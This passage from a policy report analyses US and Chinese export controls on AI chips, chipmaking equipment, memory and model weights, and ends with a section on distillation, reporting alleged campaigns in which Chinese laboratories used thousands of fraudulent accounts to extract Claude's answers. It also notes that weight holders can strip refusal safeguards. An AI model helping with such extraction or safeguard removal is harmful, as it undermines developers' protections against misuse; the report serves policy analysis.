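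BIS can add India to the list at any time, but it must first notice the need. The shipments that C4ADS found began in 2023, and BIS didn't list Malaysia until late 2026. Even a delay of a few months would leave time for large diversions, since prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted $510 million worth of servers within weeks.

Under the Diffusion Rule, the same smuggler would have gained nothing by moving from Malaysia to India, because both were in the second tier. It could have done better by buying in a first-tier country such as Taiwan, where it would have needed a false certificate instead of a licence, or by splitting the order among small buyers. At $500,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million buys about 1,000 servers, or roughly 8,000 chips. If the chips were H100s, five front companies could have bought that many in a year under the small-buyer exception, without applying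 for a licence. BIS would have had all five certificates on file, but someone would still have had to read them and question why five new companies each wanted about 1,700 chips.

The Diffusion Rule does better on this test, mainly because it covered every country. Its caps, which caused much of the anger, mattered less. They limited how much a smuggler could take through any one country, but a buyer who has deceived BIS can divert chips just as easily while staying under a cap. A lighter system could have kept the worldwide reporting and dropped the caps, so that BIS would see a sudden rise in orders from a new country while ordinary buyers there kept buying without a licence.

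The November rule instead depends on threats. If governments believe them, an unlisted country has a reason to turn smugglers away before Washington finds out. Thailand's promise to look harder at data centres suggests the pressure has some effect, though Thailand was already on the list when it made the promise.

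## Chips made outside the controls: foundries, equipment and memory

Licence requirements for exports to Malaysia or Brazil cover chips that companies such as Nvidia sell. China doesn't need those chips if it makes its own, and the Chinese company Huawei already designs AI chips called Ascend. A ban on finished chips therefore works only while China can't produce good substitutes in large numbers.

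For that reason the United States also controls what goes into making a chip. A Chinese chip designer needs a foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The most advanced is TSMC in Taiwan. A foundry inside China needs chipmaking equipment, much of it from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mainly from South Korea.

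### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

Huawei is on the Entity List, and TSMC relies on American technology, so TSMC needs a US licence to make advanced chips for Huawei. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Sophgo says it gave TSMC evidence that it had no connection to the Huawei investigation.

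Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND estimates that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, puts the figure at more than 2.9 million. Huawei's newer 910C joins two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several 910Cs too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

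A 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), so on paper the dies could supply about as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s, before any losses in packaging. That is well above the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

The performance limits should also have stopped some of these orders. In Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, two Epoch AI researchers list the 910B at 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

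376 × 16 = 6,016

That is over the 2023 limit of 4,800, so once that limit applied, it didn't matter whether the real buyer was Sophgo or Huawei. Under the 2022 definition, the 910B's links were apparently too slow for the chip to count as restricted, so an order was unlawful only if Huawei was involved.

The Commerce Department investigated TSMC, and Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that the penalty could reach $1 billion or more. TSMC says it complied with the rules.

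### Presuming that an advanced chip is restricted

A foundry may not know what it is making. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the switches that make up its circuits. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this warning sign was not enough. Some chips with fewer transistors exceed the performance limits. A customer can order a die just under the transistor threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts can forbid a foundry from studying the customer's design file, and even with the file, the foundry would find it hard to work out how fast the chip will be.

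The January 2025 rule therefore relies on things that manufacturers can check. BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a restricted data-centre chip. The manufacturer can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is approved or authorised. BIS named 33 approved companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Designers based in Taiwan or certain partner countries could count as authorised if they gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS every quarter. After 13 April 2026 a designer also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied.
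- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the density of its manufacturing process by the area of the die. A typical 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the limit works out at:

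30 billion ÷ 90 million ≈ 333 square millimetres

That is about two-fifths of the area of an H100. The count covers every die in the package, so splitting a large design into small dies and joining them doesn't avoid the rule. The rule would very probably have caught the Sophgo order, because the Ascend die is large and a Chinese company cannot become an approved designer.

A designer could still order chips below the limit, package each one separately and use more of them. Lee (2026), writing in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, describes the November 2026 rule as an attempt to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from doing this at Korean and Taiwanese foundries. The rule removes both transistor-count routes for designers in China, several other groups of countries or the five newly listed countries, and for designers whose ultimate parent is based in any of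 these places. These designers can now overcome the presumption only through their own status.

The change affects many chips besides AI chips. A Malaysian company designing a small 7-nanometre chip for cars could previously rely on the foundry's count, but now the foundry will need a licence unless BIS approves the company. Lee reports concern about lost business at Samsung's foundry and at South Korean packaging firms. Six of these firms, counting Samsung, are on the approved list.

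Chinese phone makers may be affected more, since they cannot become approved designers. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that TSMC was making phone chips for Xiaomi and Oppo, which left more capacity at SMIC, China's leading foundry, for Huawei's AI chips. If those orders now need licences and BIS refuses them, phone chips and AI chips will compete for the same Chinese production lines.

The rule still depends on the foundry finding out who owns its customer. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was using shell companies in 2025 to have TSMC make network switches and a data-centre processor, the latter on a more advanced process than Huawei's AI chips.

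### Equipment for Chinese factories

The October 2022 rule restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and BIS added more types of equipment in December 2024. But one of BIS's largest penalties concerns older restrictions on sales to SMIC.

The American company Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company began planning in spring 2020 for possible restrictions on customers such as SMIC. Under its new "dual-build" process, a plant in Massachusetts partly built each machine and sent it with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary finished and tested it, then shipped it to China.

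On 25 September 2020 BIS informed Applied Materials that it needed a licence to supply SMIC. The next day a company manager told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea". BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December. Applied Materials applied for licences to ship ion implanters directly from Massachusetts, but it also sent 54 through South Korea without a licence and attempted to send two more. The equipment, worth about $126 million, was still subject to American law after being finished in South Korea.

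Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay a penalty of about $252 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes this as the agency's second-highest penalty ever and the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods. Applied Materials (2026) attributes the shipments to a misunderstanding of how the regulations applied. The company may have misunderstood the law, but according to BIS it developed the Korean route because it expected restrictions. The fine is about 1 per cent of the company's 2022 revenue, and the settlement came more than three years after the last shipment.

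Gaps in the rules have probably let through much more equipment than this. Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules because their governments have their own controls. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt matching restrictions six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers can order several years' worth of machines while American suppliers are shut out. Some older machines also remain legal to sell to China even though they can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML can sell its NXT:1980 scanners to Chinese buyers, including some SMIC plants. These scanners project circuit patterns onto silicon and are good enough for 7-nanometre chips.

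BIS has tried to bring more foreign-made equipment under American law. In December 2024 it asserted jurisdiction over certain foreign-made items going to 16 newly listed organisations. A month later it extended this to items going to plants that make advanced logic or memory chips, whether or not their owners were on the list. This makes it harder to get equipment through a new company that isn't on the list. But the United States still needs its allies' cooperation. Acting alone, it can't stop a Swiss firm, for example, from selling vacuum parts that Chinese toolmakers need.

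### Why memory has limited Huawei

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips, linked by thousands of tiny vertical connections, that sits beside the processor. A processor die without it is of little use for running large models.

BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that the South Korean company Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, out of 11.4 million in total. Buyers had expected the restriction because officials and the press had discussed it for months. Suppliers then evaded the controls by sending China non-working chips with the memory attached, presumably so that buyers could remove it. Their consultancy believes it stopped this scheme by exposing it.

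China had obtained about 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at roughly eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues expected it to use up this stock by the end of 2025 and then depend on CXMT, its main memory maker. They forecast that CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026:

2 million ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips

By one calculation, China could make more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the dies it could produce. The Chinese government also seems to see memory as the bottleneck. In the 2025 trade talks, it asked Washington to relax the memory controls, but not to restore access to TSMC or lithography machines.

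### How many chips China makes, and how good they are

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of two or more. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cite a report of 200,000 chips, while Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put shipments at 507,000. For 2025, the figures are a reported target of 400,000 and an estimate of 805,000. Some of the difference may come from what each figure counts, since SemiAnalysis includes chips with TSMC dies. Its 2025 estimate dates from September of that year, so it is partly a forecast.

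The table uses Blablová and Rahman's specifications, with the speeds converted to TPP.

| Chip | Year | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910B | 2022 | 6,000 | 1,600 | 392 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3,300 | 900 |
| Huawei 910C | 2024 | 12,000 | 3,200 | 540 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's 910C reached about 60 per cent of the H100's performance, although its specifications suggest 76 per cent. Developers also complain that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented. Fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips reportedly work, compared with about 90 per cent at TSMC, so each working chip costs more to make.

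Blablová and Rahman find that memory speed has grown by about 24 per cent a year in Chinese chips and 13 per cent in others. At those rates, it would take about ten years to close the gap between the Chinese 910C and the Western B200. Blablová and Rahman think Chinese chips could catch up much sooner, as early as the next generation, if recent growth continues.

DeepSeek apparently used Blackwell chips for V4, and Beijing planned to let some companies buy H200s. Both suggest that China was still short of good chips in 2026.

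### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

Some critics argue that the controls will help China in the end, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and customers to improve its chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, which made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

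China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the chip controls began. A 2017 government plan named hardware as a weakness in Chinese AI. Even when Washington was willing to allow sales, Beijing protected its chipmakers by discouraging purchases of the H20 and holding back H200s. Lifting the controls would probably not end these efforts.

The extra spending has not closed the gap in quality so far either. Nvidia's best chip was about 2.6 times as fast as Huawei's in 2022 and 3 times as fast in 2024, and Huawei was still using TSMC dies.

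The argument is stronger against the ban on finished chips than against the controls on equipment and memory. The ban gives Huawei more customers, while the equipment and memory controls limit how many chips it can make for them. Relaxing those controls while keeping the ban would probably help Huawei most, because the company would keep its protected market and be able to supply it.

The memory shortage may not last. Patel and colleagues calculate that CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half its capacity, once it has the equipment to convert its ordinary memory lines. In September 2025 CXMT was not on the Entity List and had stockpiled several years' worth of tools.

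## Model weights, research and people: controlling exports of information

A smuggler has to move a server past freight agents and customs officers, but a model's weights are just a file. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Over a 10-gigabit connection, sending them takes about nine minutes:

(671 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second ≈ 537 seconds

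Someone who sends a copy of a model's weights keeps the original, and the recipient can make more copies for almost nothing. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that if weights were diverted even once, it would be difficult to stop them from spreading around the world. Weights also don't need repairs, so a developer can't hinder their use by refusing service, as Nvidia can with a smuggled server.

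A government can't take back chip designs, training methods or an engineer's knowledge once someone has shared them. It can try to control who receives this information, and it can punish people who pass it on illegally.

### When telling someone counts as an export

Besides goods, the EAR cover software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing a restricted chip design to Shenzhen or explaining it over the phone to someone there is an export, just as mailing the chip would be.

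An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An American chip designer may therefore need a licence before a Chinese colleague on a work visa can open a design file.

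The deemed-export rule does not apply to US permanent residents or people with refugee status. A Chinese citizen with a green card can lawfully learn everything an American colleague can. Taking controlled technology to Beijing would still require a licence, but BIS would struggle to prove what someone had carried there in their head. The rule also covers only technology that needs a licence for the country concerned, and most knowledge about training AI models does not.

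The exclusion for published material is a much larger limit. Information available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further is generally not subject to the EAR. Books, conference talks and freely accessible websites can qualify. The regulations also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists are free to publish and intend to share widely. A company might therefore need a licence to email a technical file to an engineer in Beijing, but not to post it on a website where anyone can download it.

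### The encryption cases

Congress or BIS could narrow the publication exclusion, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how far they could go. Courts considered this limit in the 1990s, when the government's export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon.

Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department said he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court found this restraint unconstitutional because the system gave officials wide discretion,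 set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not provide for adequate court review.

The precedent is weaker than it is often taken to be, because the appeals court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the court never issued a replacement. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the controls, and said that judges should also consider what the code can do.

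Neither case settles what would happen if the government required a licence to publish model weights. People write source code and read it to learn how a program works, but nobody writes weights by hand, and a person can learn very little from reading 671 billion numbers. A court could therefore treat weights as closer to a machine than to an essay. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a ban on posting them would apply to many people who pose no threat. The government would have a better chance of defending a narrow control on private transfers to foreign companies than a general licence requirement for publishing.

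### Classification 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule contained the only US export classification written specifically for model weights, 4E091 (4 for the computer category of the Commerce Control List, E for technology). It covered closed models, whose weights had not been published, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

BIS chose to control weights because a model is useless without them. The design and supporting code are often public, and when they aren't, working them out is easier than training a new set of weights. Developers also build in safeguards, such as training a chatbot to refuse to help make a biological weapon, but someone who has the weights can remove these more easily.

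The threshold was about 30 times the computation of DeepSeek's V3:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 30

At V3's efficiency, reaching the threshold would take about 81 million H100 hours, or roughly 11 months on a cluster of 10,000 chips. BIS set the threshold this high because weaker models were already stored worldwide and foreign developers offered similar ones. It called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. V3 performed comparably to leading American models of its time with a thirtieth of the compute that would have triggered the control, which shows the weakness of the proxy.

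Companies would have needed a licence to send covered weights anywhere. *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the United States and its 18 closest partners. However, companies based inside that group could have received weights without a licence, including at their sites in most other countries, if they met security requirements for storing them.

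BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights trained abroad on controlled American chips. A Chinese company that trained a large closed model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia would have needed a licence to move the weights to China. Doing the final adjustments on Huawei chips would not have removed the weights from American jurisdiction. But the company already controlled the file, so the rule depended on it applying for a licence before downloading the weights. For training inside the United States, BIS told cloud providers to be suspicious if the American subsidiary of a company from outside the partner group rented enough computing to train such a model. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

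Because BIS classed weights as technology, the deemed-export rule could have forced AI laboratories to get licences for many of their own staff. BIS avoided this by exempting people employed by companies based in the United States or a partner country. A Chinese citizen could therefore work on a frontier model's weights at an American laboratory without an export licence. The exemption let laboratories keep hiring foreign researchers but left them responsible for deciding whom to trust with the weights.

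Morrison Foerster reports that BIS never enforced 4E091 and that the November 2026 rule removed it. Closed weights can still need a licence under general provisions, for example if the sender knows that they are for certain military uses. *Beyond Export Controls* (May, 2025), a University of Virginia policy brief, says it is nearly impossible to prove that kind of knowledge from transfers of code or weights.

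### How an open-weight release defeats the control

4E091 did not apply to published weights, however much computation was used to train them. An American company with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to one customer in Brazil, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. If the company had instead posted the weights for anyone to download, it would have needed no licence, and laboratories in China could have had them the same day. If BIS had later decided that the model was dangerous, it could have stopped the company from distributing it but could not have deleted the copies already downloaded.

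An open release could also have loosened the controls on closed models. BIS exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because no one would have reason to steal the weaker model. The exemption applied regardless of where the open model came from, so a sufficiently good Chinese release could have freed American companies to export their weaker closed models. The exemption is sensible, but it means that developers who publish weights determine how much the government can usefully control.

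BIS also let developers add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of private training to an open model's published weights and export the result without a licence. The limit rose to a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model if that was higher. Even 2 × 10²⁵ operations is about six times the compute DeepSeek used for V3.

### Whether to restrict releases

The best argument for restricting open releases is that they weaken the chip controls. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 9,200 H100s for a year at V3's efficiency. A Chinese laboratory that downloads the model gets the results of that work without buying or renting any restricted chips. It still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it would need to train one. Safety is another reason for restrictions. BIS worried that a terrorist group with a copy of an advanced model's weights could have permanent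 access to all its abilities, and the developer of an open model can't cut off a user who misuses it.

May argues in a brief that the government has hardly tried to regulate AI software. Open-weight models and public code collections fall outside any licensing system, and May urges policymakers to look for ways to regulate transfers of weights.

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed much broader controls in the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban exports of AI technology to China and imports from it, and stop Americans from working with many Chinese institutions on AI research. Open-source developers feared that the export ban would cover weights posted online, since people in China could download them. The import ban raised the worry that an American could break the law by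 downloading DeepSeek's model. Either ban would be very hard to enforce against ordinary users, and a ban on publishing would face the constitutional objections raised in the encryption cases.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the case against restrictions when it exempted open models. Small research groups use them to study safety and build defences against cyberattacks, and small companies adapt them for specialised work such as translation software. Governments and independent researchers can examine an open model's risks directly, but they have to negotiate with the developer to examine a closed one. BIS judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now". At the time, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it believed the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

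That judgement would need revisiting if an open model could give serious help with a biological weapon. But restricting American releases now does less to hold back China, because Chinese developers publish strong models of their own. DeepSeek would keep V3 and R1 whatever the US government did, and foreign customers who could no longer download American weights could use Chinese ones. A restriction would make more sense for a model well ahead of anything already public, but its American developer would probably have commercial reasons to keep it closed anyway.

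### Hiring and published methods

BIS can control what people do as well as what they send. Its October 2022 rule required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The Dutch equipment maker ASML responded by telling its American employees to stop serving customers in China. But the rule concerned chipmaking, so it did not bar American AI researchers from taking jobs at Chinese laboratories and using general skills they had learned at home.

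A tighter rule on hiring would probably not have stopped DeepSeek. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, while about a quarter had some experience at American institutions. Those with American experience may have had a disproportionate influence, but most of the team did not need to leave China to learn how to build a leading model.

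DeepSeek's engineers could learn much of what they needed to know to build V3 from published research. The transformer, the basic design behind V3 and most other large language models, comes from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. American laboratories could in turn copy the methods DeepSeek has published. A ban on publishing would also slow down American researchers, and it couldn't apply to what is already in print.

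Commercial secrecy probably keeps more know-how from Chinese competitors than export law does. In 2025 BIS attributed part of closed models' lead to unpublished advances that let developers get more from the same amount of computing. Companies limit who can see these advances and can sue if someone takes them.

### The theft of Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems of Nvidia chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

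Ding pasted text from Google's files into Apple Notes on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped to avoid immediate detection. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded another AI company in China. Ding told potential investors that they could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as if Ding was at work there.

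Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10.

Prosecutors did not need an export classification to convict Ding. Trade-secret law covers valuable information if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so it can protect training methods that BIS has never listed. It doesn't protect anything the owner has published. It also works slowly. Ding had been uploading files for months before Google noticed, and the conviction came more than three and a half years after the first upload. A prison sentence may deter other employees, but anyone who has already read the files still knows what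 they contain.

### China's proposed list

Beijing now has AI technology of its own to protect. In July 2026 the consultancy Trivium China said Beijing was moving to limit how far Chinese open models spread abroad, while Washington was moving to limit their entry into the United States.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) lists them under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Companies could not export a banned technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one.

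The proposed bans include AI that writes malicious software and keeps altering it. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that they also cover the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work. AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities would be restricted. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would also be restricted, whatever their size. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that a model's performance matters too. A test based on rankings would keep up with new models better than one based on a fixed number of operations.

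The ministry would treat moving restricted technology out of China as an export. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would therefore need a licence, but letting the customer use it through a website, app or programming interface would not. Xie and Huang (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that the ministry also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

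| | US classification 4E091 (never enforced) | China's October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Models that use listed technologies |
| Weights already public | Outside the control | Outside the control |
| New open-weight release | No licence needed | Near-automatic licence for restricted technology |
| Use through an app or programming interface | No new restriction | Outside the control |
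| Copy on a foreign customer's servers | Licence, with an exception for companies based in partner countries | Licence for restricted technology |

The two governments differ most over new open releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes simplified licensing for open-source exports, and Xie and Huang quote the ministry's aim of letting companies export almost as soon as they report. Chinese developers would get permission easily, but they would still have to apply for it before publishing restricted technology. Beijing could stop a release before anyone abroad had a copy, which BIS could not do under 4E091. An American law with the same requirement would be a prior restraint of the kind Bernstein challenged.

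China started collecting information before the list was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports that had begun but were not complete. MOFCOM requires registration when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The exporter must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the deal's value. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

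Within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models. The practical change was therefore in Beijing's oversight of future transfers. The commerce ministry says that the controls are meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology will remain free to export. But Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A registration system would make such limits easier to impose.

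Both governments left API access unrestricted so that their companies could sell AI services abroad without handing over the weights. Foreign customers can still collect a model's answers and use them to train another model.

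## Distillation: copying abilities through a model's answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer puts many questions to the teacher, saves the answers, and trains its own student model to give similar ones. A Chinese developer can do this with a closed American model without importing a chip or obtaining the model's weights. Current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Fortune*.

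In the simplest version, the student learns to imitate the teacher's worked solutions. A developer can also have the teacher write thousands of practice problems, or grade the student's attempts for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories using the American company's model, Claude, in all these ways.

### What a student can learn

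DeepSeek measured the effect on its own models in the January 2025 paper that introduced R1. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller open models on them, including a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. For comparison, it trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

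| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The student model had about a twentieth of R1's parameters. Learning from R1 closed 78 per cent of the gap between the two in maths and 66 per cent in coding, but only 43 per cent in science. The science questions probably depend more on stored facts, which a small model has less room for.

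A small number of good examples can be enough to improve a model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Afterwards the model solved 15 of the 30 problems in the same maths competition, up from 8. That is a large gain for about seven chip-hours of training, though 30 problems is a small test.

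A student model learns mainly what the teacher's answers demonstrate. According to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*, a White House memo of April 2026 argued that copied models can match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, but cannot match their full performance. Anthropic warns that a student is also unlikely to keep the teacher's protections against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks.

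Relying on a teacher model also has a long-term drawback. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help build a training set for a larger Qwen model. They cautioned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents.

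### Why it still takes chips

The seven chip-hours in the *s1* experiment leave out almost all the computing that went into the student. Alibaba had already trained that Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3, and at V3's efficiency it would take about 2.8 million chip-hours. The thousand examples worked because the model already knew a lot of mathematics. A developer without the chips to train a strong base model would have to start from someone else's open-weight release.

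Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because doing it at scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly right. Collecting the teacher's answers requires no restricted chips in China, since the teacher runs on the American provider's servers. Training a large student model on those answers does require restricted chips, as does any reinforcement learning that follows.

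Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that Anthropic accuses of distillation, apparently still depends heavily on chips. It normally has a major release about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

### The allegations

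OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, soon after R1 came out, and told the *Financial Times* that it had found evidence. The Decoder reported that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had blocked suspicious accounts. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, claimed there was "substantial evidence", but OpenAI did not publish it. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, as Defense One (2026) reported.

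Anthropic published its findings on three Chinese laboratories that month, including numbers. In June it made a larger accusation, against Alibaba, in a letter to two senators. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the letter.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the first three companies together | Reasoning, grading answers |
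| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | | Coding and coordinating tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | |

The Alibaba campaign allegedly ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026, an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

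Anthropic attributed the first three campaigns with "high confidence", using network addresses and data attached to the requests. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a student model learned. DeepSeek's total, the smallest in the table, is still 150 times the number of examples in the *s1* experiment.

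The US government has since made similar accusations. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

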